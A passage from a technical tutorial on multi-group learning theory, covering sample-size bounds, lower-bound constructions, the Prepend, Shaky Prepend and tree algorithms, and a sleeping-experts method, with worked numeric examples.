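| Group mass | Members in the sample | One group and one predictor | 1,000 groups and 1,000 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
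| 10% | 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 13.6 | 29.6 |

The margin roughly doubles when the number of pairs increases from one to a million, but it grows tenfold when a group's mass falls from 10% to 0.1%.

A large number of groups can require a very large sample even though |G| is inside a logarithm. If K groups are disjoint, their masses add up to at most 1, so the smallest has a mass of at most 1/K. To include enough members of that group, the total sample must grow at least in proportion to K. For example, suppose there are 1,000 groups and we need 2,120 members of each, as one fixed predictor requires. If the groups are disjoint and equally large, the sample must contain 2.12 million people. If they overlap and each contains half the population, about 4,240 people are enough, or 1/500 as many.

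Families built from combinations of attributes have the same problem. Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 59,049 groups, and estimating one predictor's error to within 0.05 on all of them takes about 2,935 members of each. The 1,024 groups that specify all ten attributes are disjoint, so the smallest makes up at most 1/1,024 of the population. The sample must therefore contain at least 3 million people. Restricting the guarantee to groups that make up at least 1% of the population reduces this to about 294,000, but excludes most of the 1,024 narrowest groups.

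A developer can also recruit extra members of a small group directly. This is far cheaper than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample, but it changes the make-up of the sample for every overlapping group. If a hospital recruits extra women over 80, older women will be overrepresented in its sample of women, and it will have to weight the records to correct its estimates for women.

### Infinite group families

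The union bound doesn't work for infinitely many groups, because the sum of their failure probabilities is unbounded. Infinite families of groups are common, though. For example, "patients older than t" defines a group for every possible age t.

The solution is to count the ways the family can divide the people in a sample. Each group in the example contains everybody above some age cut-off. If k patients are sorted by age, the cut-offs can divide them in at most k + 1 ways, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. Two cut-offs that divide the sample in the same way give identical estimates for their groups.

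For a general family, the number of divisions depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can divide in every possible way. The age groups have a VC dimension of 1 because they can include or exclude any single patient, but can never include a younger patient and exclude an older one. A family with VC dimension d can divide k points in at most (2k)ᵈ ways. The logarithm of this bound, d·ln(2k), replaces ln|G|. The same method of counting applies to an infinite benchmark class.

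Tosh and Hsu prove uniform convergence in this form. If d bounds the complexity of both the groups and the benchmarks, every estimate is accurate to within a constant times

√( (d·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / N(g) ).

Finding a suitable predictor is harder, because an algorithm cannot keep a separate entry for each of infinitely many groups. Sun and colleagues solve this for the zero-one loss by splitting the sample in half. In the first half, they keep one representative of all the groups that contain exactly the same people there, and run ERM on each representative. This leaves finitely many groups and benchmarks, so they can run the finite algorithm on the second half. The method works because two groups that agree on a whole sample of n people probably differ on only a small share of the population, of order d·ln(n)/n. The resulting excess error is at most a constant times

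√( (d_H + d_G)·ln(n/δ) / (n·P(g)) ),

where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the benchmark class and the group family.

VC dimension can be a better measure for finite families too. A thousand age cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, the same as two cut-offs, because neighbouring groups are so similar that a good estimate for one is nearly a good estimate for the next.

### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

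Sun and colleagues prove that no data requirement that omits |G| can suffice for all families of groups, so even a sharper argument than the crude union bound could not remove it altogether. The result was widely expected, but they believe nobody had written out a proof before.

In a version of their example, each input is a list of 500 fair coin flips. Each flip defines two groups, the inputs where it landed heads and the inputs where it landed tails, so there are 1,000 groups, each with a mass of 1/2. One flip affects the label, and the learner does not know which one. The label is 1 with probability 55% if that flip landed heads and 45% if it landed tails. The benchmarks are "always 0" and "always 1".

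On each of the hidden flip's two groups, the better benchmark errs 45% of the time. On every other group, both benchmarks err 50% of the time, and so does any other predictor that ignores the hidden flip. The learner can meet the guarantee by predicting 1 when the hidden flip is heads and 0 when it is tails, but it has to find that flip first. If it follows a wrong one, it errs 50% of the time on both of the hidden flip's groups, five percentage points more than the better benchmark.

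The natural way to find the hidden flip is to count how often each flip agrees with the label. In 1,000 examples, the hidden flip agrees about 550 times and any other flip about 500 times, each with a standard deviation of 16. If there were only one other flip, the hidden one would have the higher count about 99% of the time. But with 499 others, the highest of their counts is typically about 548, so the hidden flip comes out on top only slightly more than half the time.

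With m flips, the highest count among the wrong ones exceeds a wrong flip's expected count by roughly √(n·ln(m)/2), by chance. If the hidden flip changes the label's probability by b in each direction, its count exceeds that same expected count by about n·b. The hidden flip therefore has the highest count reliably only when n is larger than about ln(m)/(2b²), which contains the same ln(m) as the union bound.

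The learner cannot do better by following several flips at once, because there is a limit on how closely one predictor can follow two independent flips. An agreement of 1 means that the predictor always follows a flip, and 0 means that it is unrelated to the flip. A predictor's agreements with two different flips add up to at most √2. If it follows a wrong flip most closely, its agreement with the hidden flip is therefore at most √2/2, or about 0.71. Its average excess error on the hidden flip's two groups is then at least (1 − 0.71)·b = 0.29b.

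It remains to show that every learner, however it analyses the data, will often follow a wrong flip most closely. Sun and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of m possibilities from noisy data. They set b = (1/8)·√(ln(2m)/n) and find that, for at least one position of the hidden flip, the learner goes wrong with probability at least 13/24. From this they conclude that every learner faces some population in which, with probability at least 1/4, some group has an excess error of at least

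(1/64)·√( ln(2·|G|) / (n·P(g)) ).

The benchmark class has only two members, so the logarithm is due entirely to the groups. Other families of 1,000 groups may be easier, because the coin-flip groups are about as varied as 1,000 groups can be. Their VC dimension is 9, whereas 1,000 age cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1.

Okoroafor proves a corresponding lower bound in terms of VC dimension, for the version of the guarantee that weights each group's excess error by its mass. Under the zero-one loss, every learner needs at least

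c·(d_G + d_H + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples for some constant c. The proof shows that any multi-group learner can also solve two ordinary agnostic learning problems, one with the benchmark class H and one with a class whose VC dimension is d_G, and then applies the known lower bound for such problems. There is no γ in this formula because the weighted guarantee already allows small groups a larger excess. The bound describes how the requirement grows but is useless as a number, since c is about 1 in 12.6 million. With d_G = d_H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, it comes to less than one example.

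### Naming the group in advance

Suppose an examiner picks one group before sampling and checks the predictor only on that group. Whether this removes the logarithm depends on whether the learner knows which group the examiner picked.

If the examiner names the group to the learner, the coin-flip problem becomes easy, because the learner can look only at that group's members and predict their majority label. With two benchmarks and one group, the data needed does not depend on the number of flips.

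Even if the examiner keeps the group secret, the learner needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups to get its failure probability below about 27%, as a short extension of the proof by Sun and colleagues shows. With a smaller sample, the learner follows a wrong flip most closely with probability at least 13/24. Whenever it does, its average excess error on the hidden flip's two groups is at least 0.29b, so at least one of them has an excess that large. One of the two groups must therefore have that excess with probability at least half of 13/24, or about 27%, and an examiner who picks that group in advance will catch the learner at least that often.

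In this example, then, the logarithm arises because the learner does not know which group matters. In other problems it arises because the learner must get every group right, and fewer examples are needed if the guarantee only has to hold for one group fixed in advance, even if the learner is not told which one. Suppose there are 1,000 disjoint groups of equal size, and everyone in a group has the same label. If the benchmarks are "always 0" and "always 1", every group has an error-free benchmark, so the problem is group-realizable. The learner knows a group's label after seeing one example from it, but can only guess the label of a group it has never seen.

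After 3,000 draws, a group chosen in advance has about a 5% chance of being missing from the sample. But on average about 50 of the 1,000 groups are still missing, so the learner almost certainly had to guess the label of at least one group. A 95% chance of seeing every group takes about 9,900 draws. Working out how many draws it takes to see every group is known as the coupon collector's problem.

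*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that, in the group-realizable setting, the best achievable error can rise from order 1/n for a single unknown group to order ln(n)/n for all groups at once, if the family is rich enough. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) also finds an extra logarithm when the labels follow some rule in a known class. If d measures the complexity of that class, then for every learner there is a rule and a population for which the worst group's error is at least

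(d / (1024·n))·ln(n/d)

with probability above 1/2. The paper's upper bound on the data needed contains the square of a logarithm, so the exact price is still open.

This difference matters when comparing published guarantees. The main bound in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) holds with probability 1 − δ for each group separately, and the paper notes that it does not hold for all groups simultaneously. Replacing δ with δ/|G| makes such a result simultaneous, by the union bound. If the original sample size contains ln(1/δ), this adds ln|G| to that term, so a reader who compares the formulas without this change would underestimate how much data the result needs to cover all groups at once.

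### Training separately on every membership pattern

Running ERM separately on each set of people who belong to exactly the same groups, such as women over 60 who don't smoke, also works in principle. But it wastes data because it never uses examples from one set to learn about another.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this drawback with an example in which all the patterns are alike. The population has m regions of equal size, and each of the m groups leaves out a different region and contains everyone else. No two regions belong to the same set of groups, so every region is a separate pattern. The benchmarks are again "always 0" and "always 1". The label is 1 with probability 55% in every region, so "always 1" is the best benchmark for every group, and ERM on a sample of 10,000 people will almost certainly find it.

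If there are 100 regions with 100 examples each, pattern-by-pattern training gets the majority label wrong in about 13% of them. In those regions it errs 55% of the time instead of 45%, so its excess error on each group averages about 1.3 percentage points. With the same total sample and the same relation between inputs and labels, but 1,000 regions of ten examples each, it gets the majority label wrong in about 26% of the regions, and the average excess doubles to 2.6 points.

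In general, Sun and colleagues prove that the excess error of this method can be at least

(1/256)·√( |G| / (n·P(g)) )

with probability at least 1/3. The better method has √(ln|G|) in place of √|G|. For 1,000 groups, |G| is 1,000 and ln|G| is about 7, so the data needed for a given tolerance can grow by a factor of order 1,000 with one method and of order 7 with the other.

The square root comes from splitting a group's examples among its patterns. Suppose a group consists of k patterns, and its N(g) examples are spread evenly over them. ERM on each pattern then has only N(g)/k examples, so the usual bound on its excess error is √k times larger than with all N(g). Averaging over the patterns does not reduce that bound. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) analyses separate training in a related setting, where every group is a union of the smallest groups in a hierarchy.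 Its proof also bounds the excess error on each of the smallest groups and then combines the bounds.

The example has only as many patterns as groups, far below the limit of 2 to the power |G|, but the coin-flip problem with 20 flips has 40 groups and 2²⁰ patterns, more than a million. A sample of 10,000 people covers less than 1% of these patterns, so the method has no data for almost everyone else and its predictions for them are guesses. Its excess error on the hidden flip's groups is therefore close to the full five points. Yet the same sample is large enough to identify the hidden flip, which agrees with the label about 5,500 times, compared with about 5,100 times for the closest of the other 19 flips.

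Pattern-by-pattern training can do better on a group than any single benchmark when there are few patterns and the best benchmark differs between them. A developer should therefore count the patterns before ruling it out. Hsu's family of 12 groups for predicting employment could in principle have 4,096 patterns, but there are only 28 if each person has one of seven races, one of two sexes and one of two age ranges. A large census sample may contain enough people in most of those 28.

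### The cost of the original method

Rothblum and Yona's original algorithm also needs a sample that grows only with the logarithm of |G|, but the other terms in its sample bound are much larger. It learns a probability for each input, aiming to make labels drawn from these probabilities hard to tell apart from real ones. For each pair of a group and a benchmark, a test uses a batch of examples to check whether the predictor does about as well as that benchmark on members of that group. If the labels came from the learned probabilities, a predictor based on those probabilities would pass nearly every time. So if the tests give similar results on real labels, the predictor must do well on those too.

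Each batch must be large enough to contain sufficient members of the smallest group, which introduces the factor 1/γ. The expensive part is making the tests' pass rates on real and simulated labels nearly equal. If they may differ by at most τ, the data needed grows as 1/τ⁴, and the proof sets τ to δ/4. The sample size in Rothblum and Yona's paper is therefore of order

m_H·ln(|H|·|G|/ε) / (δ⁴·γ),

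where m_H is the number of examples that ordinary agnostic learning needs for the class H, which is of order ln(|H|/δ)/ε².

Tosh and Hsu, citing a personal communication from Rothblum and Yona, report a larger bound in which m_H is raised to the fourth power, so the bound grows as 1/(ε⁸·δ⁴·γ). With ε = δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula in the original paper is 160,000 times Tosh and Hsu's own bound, and the fourth-power version is about 10¹³ times their bound.

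The original bound grows especially fast as the required confidence rises. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% divides δ by five, so the factor 1/δ⁴ grows 625-fold. In the union-bound calculation with a million pairs, the same change increases the amount of data needed by only about 9%. But Rothblum and Yona's algorithm also works for some losses that are not averages over individuals, such as calibration loss, whereas Tosh and Hsu's bound applies only to losses that score one person at a time.

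## Training by correcting one group at a time

The simplest known method for overlapping groups, which Tosh and Hsu call Prepend, starts with a predictor trained by ordinary ERM and corrects it one group at a time. It produces a decision list, which checks groups in order and applies the rule attached to the first group containing the input. Prepend can need far more data than the best methods, but anyone can trace each of its predictions to one group and one benchmark rule.

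### The algorithm

1. Run ERM on the whole training sample. The benchmark it returns is the first version of the list, and it will always be the last entry, for people whom no earlier entry covers.
2. For each group g and benchmark h, compute the gap Lₙ(f | g) − Lₙ(h | g), where f is the current list. This is how much better h does than the list on the sample's members of g.
3. Find the pair whose gap exceeds the tolerance by the most. If its gap is at least the tolerance, put the pair at the front of the list. From then on, h makes the predictions for all members of g, and everyone else's predictions stay the same.
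4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every gap is below the tolerance.

The tolerance can vary between groups, and small groups usually get a larger one. The best benchmark for a group does not depend on the current list, so in step 2 the algorithm can run ERM once on each group's members and then compare the list with only one rule per group.

The algorithm stops only when the multi-group guarantee holds on the training sample. We still need to show that it does stop and that the guarantee carries over from the sample to the population.

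### The three-region example

In the three-region example, the best benchmark errs on 5/12 of {a, c} and on 1/4 of {b, c}. Suppose that the sample is large enough to match the population and that the tolerance is 0.1. Prepend then makes two corrections:

| Decision list | Everyone | Group {a, c} | Group {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 7/16 | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| 0 on {a, c}, otherwise 1 | 5/16 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
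| 1 on {b, c}, otherwise 0 on {a, c}, otherwise 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

ERM returns "always 1", which has an excess error of 1/6 on {a, c}. Prepend therefore puts "0 on {a, c}" at the front. This fixes region a but makes region c worse, so {b, c} now has an excess error of 1/6. Prepend then puts "1 on {b, c}" at the front, which restores the prediction of 1 in region c without changing region a. No benchmark now beats the list on either group, so the algorithm stops. The final list predicts 0 on a and 1 on b and c.

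Sometimes a group needs more than one correction. Suppose 20% of people belong only to group A, 30% only to group B, 10% to both and 40% to neither. The label is 1 for everyone in A, 2 for everyone only in B and 0 for the rest, and the benchmarks are "always 0", "always 1" and "always 2". ERM picks "always 0", which is wrong for 60% of people. Prepend first corrects A to 1 and then B to 2. The second correction lowers B's error but is wrong for people in both groups, so A's error rises from 0 to 1/3. Prepend then puts "1 on A" at the front of the list again, which removes the remaining errors. The older entry for A no longer has any effect, so the developer can delete it.

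### Why the algorithm stops

A correction changes predictions only inside one group, so its effect on overall error is the group's share of the sample times the gap:

Lₙ(old list) − Lₙ(new list) = Pₙ(g) · ( Lₙ(old list | g) − Lₙ(h | g) ) ≥ Pₙ(g) · ε.

Here Pₙ(g) is the share of the sample in g. In the three-region example, each correction lowers overall error by 3/4 · 1/6 = 1/8, from 7/16 to 5/16 and then to 3/16.

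Error cannot fall below zero, so if ERM's predictor has a sample error of α and every group makes up at least a share γ of the sample, there can be at most α/(γ·ε) corrections. In the three-region example with a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most five. With an initial error of 20%, a smallest group making up 1% of the sample and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 400 corrections, regardless of the number of groups.

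The same argument works if the algorithm runs on the whole population instead of a sample. So for any loss that scores one person at a time, some decision list with at most 1/(γ·ε) corrections meets the guarantee. Making the best prediction for every input would also meet it, but that rule could be far more complicated than a list of benchmarks.

### What the corrections cost in data

Prepend overfits because it uses the same sample to choose every correction. Take the 1,000 coin-flip groups and the two benchmarks from the previous section, but suppose that none of the flips affects the label, so every predictor has a true error of 50%. In a sample of 1,000 people, ERM's predictor typically errs on about 49%. On the group where it does worst, it errs on about 54% of the members by chance, while the other benchmark errs on only 46%. With a tolerance of 0.05, Prepend switches to the other benchmark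 on that group, which lowers the list's sample error to about 45% but leaves its true error at 50%.

The list now looks five percentage points better on the sample than it really is. With real groups and labels, the same effect can hide a violation, so the algorithm might stop while a group still has a large excess error.

The estimates that the previous section made accurate for every benchmark on every group do not solve this, because the list is not a benchmark. Tosh and Hsu extend them to every list that the algorithm could return. A list with T corrections contains T groups and T + 1 benchmarks, so there are at most |G|^T · |H|^(T+1) such lists. The logarithm of that number is about T times ln(|G|·|H|), so the union bound requires about T times as much data as it does for single benchmarks. Since T can be as large as 1/(γ·ε), the total sample must be of order

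1/(γ·ε) · ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / (γ·ε²) = ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / (γ²·ε³).

Halving the tolerance therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the best methods.

If the smallest group is 1% of the population and the tolerance is 0.05, T can be as large as 2,000. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 benchmarks, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 22 million members of each group to estimate every possible list's error to within 0.025, compared with 14,004 for single benchmarks.

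This worst case is often too pessimistic. Only the newest entry for each group matters, so a list never needs more than |G| corrections, however small the tolerance. With Hsu's 12 groups, T is at most 12. The developer can also use the number of corrections the algorithm actually made. If it stops after five, about 72,000 members of each group are enough for the same precision, and that figure includes an allowance for not knowing the number of corrections in advance.

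For a fixed sample, Tosh and Hsu bound the excess error on every group by

22 · ( ln(8·|G|·|H|/δ) / (γ·N(g)) )^(1/3),

where N(g) is the number of sample members in g. The smallest group affects the bound for every other group, because γ determines how many corrections the algorithm might make. Adding one group with a mass of 1% to a family whose smallest group was half the population makes the bound for the large groups about 3.7 times as high. A similar bound holds for infinite families, with VC dimension in place of the number of groups.

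### Adding noise to the comparisons

Counting every possible list protects against overfitting after the fact. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) reduces overfitting during training by adding random noise to the comparisons. The idea comes from differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Differential privacy was developed to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits overfitting. If no single record has much influence on which list the algorithm produces, the list cannot depend heavily on chance patterns in one sample.

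Shaky Prepend differs from Prepend in three ways:

- It multiplies each gap by the group's share of the sample and compares the result, Pₙ(g) · ( Lₙ(f | g) − Lₙ(h | g) ), with a single threshold λ. This matches the version of the guarantee that weights excess error by group mass.
- It adds fresh noise to every comparison, and also to the threshold, which gets new noise after each correction.
- It goes through the pairs in a fixed order, makes the first correction that passes the noisy test and starts again from the beginning. It stops when it has gone through all the pairs without making a correction.

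Zhang and colleagues can calibrate the noise because changing one record in a sample of n changes a weighted gap by at most 4/n. Noise much larger than 4/n but much smaller than λ hides the record's influence and still lets the algorithm detect real violations. The sparse vector technique keeps the privacy loss low by making it depend mainly on the number of corrections, so a million comparisons that lead to no correction add little to it.

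A rough calculation that ignores constants and logarithms shows why the noise helps. Each correction lowers overall error by about λ or more, so there are at most about 1/λ corrections. Without noise, counting lists gives an estimation error of about √(T/n), which is 1/√(λ·n) when T = 1/λ. The best threshold makes this equal to λ:

λ = 1/√(λ·n), so λ = n^(−1/3).

With noise of size λ, each correction has a privacy cost of about 1/(n·λ), and the total cost grows only with the square root of the number of corrections. A theorem about differential privacy says that the estimation error is at most of the same order as this total cost, √(1/λ) · 1/(n·λ). Setting that equal to λ gives

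λ = 1/(n·λ^(3/2)), so λ = n^(−2/5).

For a sample of a million people, n^(−1/3) is 0.01 and n^(−2/5) is about 0.004. Halving the excess error takes 5.7 times as much data at Shaky Prepend's n^(−2/5) rate, compared with eight times as much at the n^(−1/3) rate.

The two methods also depend differently on group size. Up to logarithms, Zhang and colleagues bound the excess error on a group by

n^(−2/5) / Pₙ(g).

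Shaky Prepend clearly improves on Prepend for large groups, because the smallest group no longer affects their bound. But the bound grows faster as a group's own mass shrinks. To reach a tolerance ε on a smallest group of mass γ, Shaky Prepend needs a sample of order 1/(ε^2.5 · γ^2.5), compared with 1/(ε³ · γ²) for Prepend. By these rates, Shaky Prepend needs less data for that group only if the tolerance is smaller than the group's mass. With a tolerance of 0.05, it needs half as much data as Prepend when the smallest group has a mass of 20%, but 2.2 times as much when the mass is 1%.

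The different dependence on group size comes from the weighted threshold, not the noise. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version without noise, called Group Prepend. They state a bound of order n^(−1/3)/√Pₙ(g) for it, but their proof also contains a term of order n^(−1/3)/Pₙ(g), which is larger than the stated bound when the group is small enough. Adding noise improves the power of n in that term but leaves the dependence on Pₙ(g) unchanged.

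As with the other methods, the proof's constants are too large to use directly. For a million people, 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and 95% confidence, the proof sets λ above 6. A weighted gap cannot exceed 1, so the algorithm would return ERM's predictor. Zhang and colleagues instead choose λ and the amount of noise with a separate validation set.

Training is random, so repeating it on the same data may produce a different decision list. Once trained, though, a list always gives the same prediction for a given input. The method has to go through every pair of a group and a benchmark, so it does not yet work for infinite classes.

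When predictions are numbers, such as probabilities, Zhang and colleagues also consider partial corrections, which move the old prediction a fraction η of the way to the benchmark's prediction instead of replacing it. Their bound for partial corrections is 1/η times as large and requires a convex loss, such as the squared loss. Partial corrections allow many more intermediate predictors, but a prediction may then blend several benchmarks, so a reader can't trace it to one rule.

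### Why scoring each pair is not enough

It would be simpler to give every pair of a group and a benchmark a score, based only on the group's size and the benchmark's error on it, and sort the list by score. There would be no need for repeated comparisons. But, as Hsu pointed out, those two numbers cannot settle which group's rule should come first in an overlap. The proof by Tosh and Hsu uses three labels, but two are enough with the regions and groups of the three-region example. Consider two populations, P and Q, with the following shares of people who have label 1:

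| Population | Region a | Region b | Region c |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Q | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |

The regions have the same sizes in P and Q, so each group has a mass of 3/4 in both. In both populations, "always 0" errs on 5/12 of {a, c} and 7/12 of {b, c}, and "always 1" errs on 7/12 of {a, c} and 5/12 of {b, c}. Every pair therefore gets the same score in P as in Q, and sorting by score produces the same list.

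That list makes a single prediction for everyone in c. If the prediction is 0, the list fails in P. It errs on 5/8 of c and, whatever it predicts in b, on half of b, for a total of 7/12 of {b, c}. The best benchmark errs on 5/12, so the excess error is 1/6. If the prediction is 1, the same calculation gives an excess error of 1/6 on {a, c} in Q. (The excess in Tosh and Hsu's own example is 1/8.)

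Prepend gets both populations right with one correction each. In P, ERM returns "always 0" and Prepend corrects {b, c} to 1. In Q, ERM returns "always 1" and Prepend corrects {a, c} to 0. The pairs' scores cannot distinguish P from Q, but Prepend measures overall error and the error of a list that mixes the two rules, and either of these can.

Adding the overlap to the family as a third group would also solve the problem here, because the list could check the smallest group first. But in a large family, adding every overlap and giving each its own rule amounts to training separately on every membership pattern, which wastes data.

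### Nested groups

The conflict over which group's predictor to use in an overlap disappears if the groups are nested, meaning that whenever two groups overlap, one contains the other. Dividing people by race, then each racial group by sex, then each of those groups by age produces nested groups. For nested groups, *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* gives an algorithm, MGL-Tree, that is about as simple as Prepend but needs much less data.

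The groups form a tree with the whole population at the top, where each group's parent is the smallest other group that contains it. The algorithm first runs ERM on everyone, then visits each remaining group once, always after its parent. At each group, it compares the rule inherited from the parent with the rule that ERM finds using only the group's members. The group gets the new rule if that lowers its sample error by at least a set margin, and otherwise keeps the inherited one. A new person gets the rule of the smallest group that contains them.

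To see why this works, let t be the largest error in the sample estimates for any benchmark on a given group, and set the margin to 2t. There are two cases.

If the group gets its own rule, that rule's sample error on the group is at least 2t lower than the inherited rule's. Each rule's sample error is within t of its true error, so the new rule's true error is no higher than the inherited rule's. The change therefore cannot raise the true error on this group or on any group that contains it, and it does not affect groups disjoint from it. By the usual argument for ERM, the new rule's excess error on the group is at most 2t.

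A group keeps the inherited rule only if its own rule would have lowered its error in the sample by less than 2t. Each error estimate can be off by up to t, so the excess error is less than 4t.

The analysis of the tree needs accurate estimates only for single benchmarks, because all of a group's members still share one inherited rule when the algorithm reaches them. When groups overlap, a list may already apply several rules inside a group, and the algorithm chose that combination by looking at the sample. The analysis of Prepend therefore also has to count lists.

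The excess error is therefore of order √( ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / N(g) ), which is near-optimal. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and a tolerance of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 56,000 members of each group, four times the 14,004 needed to choose a good benchmark for each group separately. (The paper's own constants are looser and give about 17 million.)

The algorithm keeps the parent's rule for a group unless the group's own rule beats it by a certain margin, which is larger for smaller groups. With a million pairs of groups and benchmarks and 95% confidence, the margin is 6 percentage points for a group with 10,000 members in the sample and 19 points for one with 1,000. A rule trained on a small group might suit it better, but it might also just fit chance patterns, and the margin guards against that.

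However, a nested family leaves out many groups. If the tree divides people by race and then by sex, it contains Black women but not women as a whole. The guarantee still covers women indirectly, because their excess error is at most the average of the tolerances for women of each race, weighted by group size. With six racial groups of equal size, this average is about √6, or 2.4, times the tolerance women would have as their own group. Dividing by sex first would solve this for women but create the same problem for each racial group.

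### When a readable predictor is worth the data

For overlapping groups, the main alternative is the randomized method in the next section, which needs a near-optimal amount of data. Its predictor chooses a rule at random for each prediction, so two patients with identical records can get different answers. A decision list or tree always gives identical records the same answer, and it shows which group and benchmark produced that answer.

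The next table compares how much data each method needs to reach a tolerance ε on the smallest group, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two columns compare each method with the randomized one at ε = 0.05.

| Method | Groups | Order of the sample size | Smallest group 20% | Smallest group 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Any | 1/(ε²·γ) | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | Nested | 1/(ε²·γ) | 1 | 1 |
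| Prepend | Any | 1/(ε³·γ²) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Shaky Prepend | Any | 1/(ε^2.5 · γ^2.5) | 50 | 4,500 |

If the groups are nested, the tree is the obvious choice, because it is readable at no extra cost in the order of the sample size. If they overlap, a list is most attractive when there are few groups, or when someone must be able to explain and reproduce individual decisions, as in a loan appeal. It also suits a model that will need further repairs after deployment, because fixing a newly discovered problem only requires adding an entry. (The bias-bounty scheme works this way.)

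With many small, overlapping groups, Prepend's advance guarantee usually requires more data than is available, but the algorithm may still work well. The large factors in the table are worst-case bounds, and an actual run may need only a few corrections. A developer can run Prepend, count the corrections and measure the finished list's errors on new data. If those errors are low enough, the developer doesn't need to meet the worst-case data requirement.

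Readability also has limits. Each entry's meaning depends on all the entries before it, so a list with 400 corrections is hard to understand as a whole, even though each prediction is easy to trace. If the benchmarks are neural networks, the list shows which network made a prediction but not why. If an entry applies a separate rule to Black applicants, anyone who reads the list can see it, which helps an auditor but also makes a claim of disparate treatment easier to prove.

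## Training with sleeping experts

Prepend needs extra data because it chooses every correction using the same sample. Tosh and Hsu avoid this with a second method, which goes through the training examples one at a time and predicts each example's label before learning from it. Each example is therefore a fair test of what the method has learned so far. The method comes from online learning, the study of learners that make predictions in sequence.

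### Learning from experts

Suppose a learner has to make n predictions, one per round, with advice from K experts. An expert here is any source of predictions, such as a benchmark rule. The learner gives each expert a weight, which starts at 1. In each round it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that expert's advice. The true label then reveals how every expert did, and the learner updates the weights:

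new weight = old weight · ( 1 + η · (learner's loss − expert's loss) ).

The learner's loss in this formula is its expected loss, which is the weighted average of the experts' losses. The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1/2. Experts that do better than the learner gain weight, and experts that do worse lose it. Theorists call this approach multiplicative weights. (A better-known version multiplies each weight by exp(−η · expert's loss), which has a similar effect.)

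With a suitable η, the learner's regret against every expert is at most 2√(n·ln K), even if an adversary chooses the labels. For K = 1,000 experts and n = 10,000 rounds, the bound is 526, or about 5.3 percentage points per round, and the per-round bound falls as n grows.

The learner has to pick at random, because an adversary could make any predictable learner wrong in every round. If the two experts are "always 0" and "always 1", one of them is right in at least half of the n rounds, so a predictable learner's regret could be at least n/2.

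### One expert for each pair

Ordinary regret covers all rounds, so it gives no protection to a small group. Sleeping experts solve this problem. A sleeping expert gives advice only in some rounds, and the learner's regret against it counts only those rounds. Blum and Lykouris saw that this matches what each group wants from a predictor. Tosh and Hsu then used the idea to train a predictor on a fixed sample:

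1. Create an expert for every pair of a benchmark h and a group g, which makes K = |G|·|H| experts. Give each a weight of 1.
2. Take the next training example (x, y). The pair (h, g) is awake if x is in g, and its advice is then h(x).
3. Divide the weight of each awake pair by the total weight of all awake pairs. The results are the probabilities with which the learner follows each pair.
4. Use the label y to update the weights of the awake pairs, and leave the other weights alone.
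5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all n examples, keeping a record of the weights before each update.

To predict for a new person, the finished predictor picks one of the n recorded sets of weights at random. It then picks one of the pairs awake for that person, with probability proportional to its recorded weight, and applies that pair's benchmark. In effect, it averages the weightings from all rounds. Adding the whole population as a group ensures that some pair is always awake.

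### Three updates

The three-region example has two benchmarks and two groups, so there are four experts. Suppose η is 0.2 and the first three people come from region a with label 0, region b with label 1 and region c with label 1. The weights change as follows:

| After | 0 on {a, c} | 1 on {a, c} | 0 on {b, c} | 1 on {b, c} | Chance of predicting 1 in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
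| Person in a, label 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 47.5% |
| Person in b, label 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Person in c, label 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 55% |

For the first person, only the two experts for {a, c} are awake. They have equal weights, so the learner's expected loss is 1/2. The expert "0 on {a, c}" has a loss of 0, so its weight rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2 · 1/2 = 1.1. The second update raises the weight of "1 on {b, c}" by the same factor.

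The third person wakes all four experts, and the two heaviest give opposite advice. Neither group's expert takes precedence. The learner predicts 1 with probability 2/4, then sees the label and moves weight towards the experts that were right.

As a side effect, the third update raises the chance of predicting 1 in region a from 45% back to 50%, because each expert for {a, c} makes the same prediction in a and c. The increase is temporary. "Always 0" errs on 5/12 of {a, c} and "always 1" on 7/12, so over many rounds "0 on {a, c}" outweighs "1 on {a, c}". Likewise, "1 on {b, c}" outweighs "0 on {b, c}".

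That leaves two experts with large weights, which disagree only in region c. In that region, "0 on {a, c}" is wrong for 5/8 of people and "1 on {b, c}" is wrong for 3/8, so weight gradually moves to "1 on {b, c}". People in region a do not move it back, because an expert gains weight only when its loss is lower than the learner's, and the learner already predicts 0 there. The learner therefore ends up predicting 0 in region a and 1 in regions b and c, the same rule that Prepend produced.

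### Why the regret is small on every group

The proof relies on the total weight staying constant. The learner's loss is the weighted average of the awake experts' losses, so the weight that some awake experts gain equals the weight that others lose. Since the total stays at K, no expert's weight can exceed K.

Take any pair (h, g), and let r be the learner's loss minus h's loss in a round when the pair is awake. The pair's final weight is the product of its factors 1 + η·r, so the logarithms of those factors add up to at most ln K. For any z of at least −1/2, ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z². Since r² is at most 1 and the pair is awake N(g) times,

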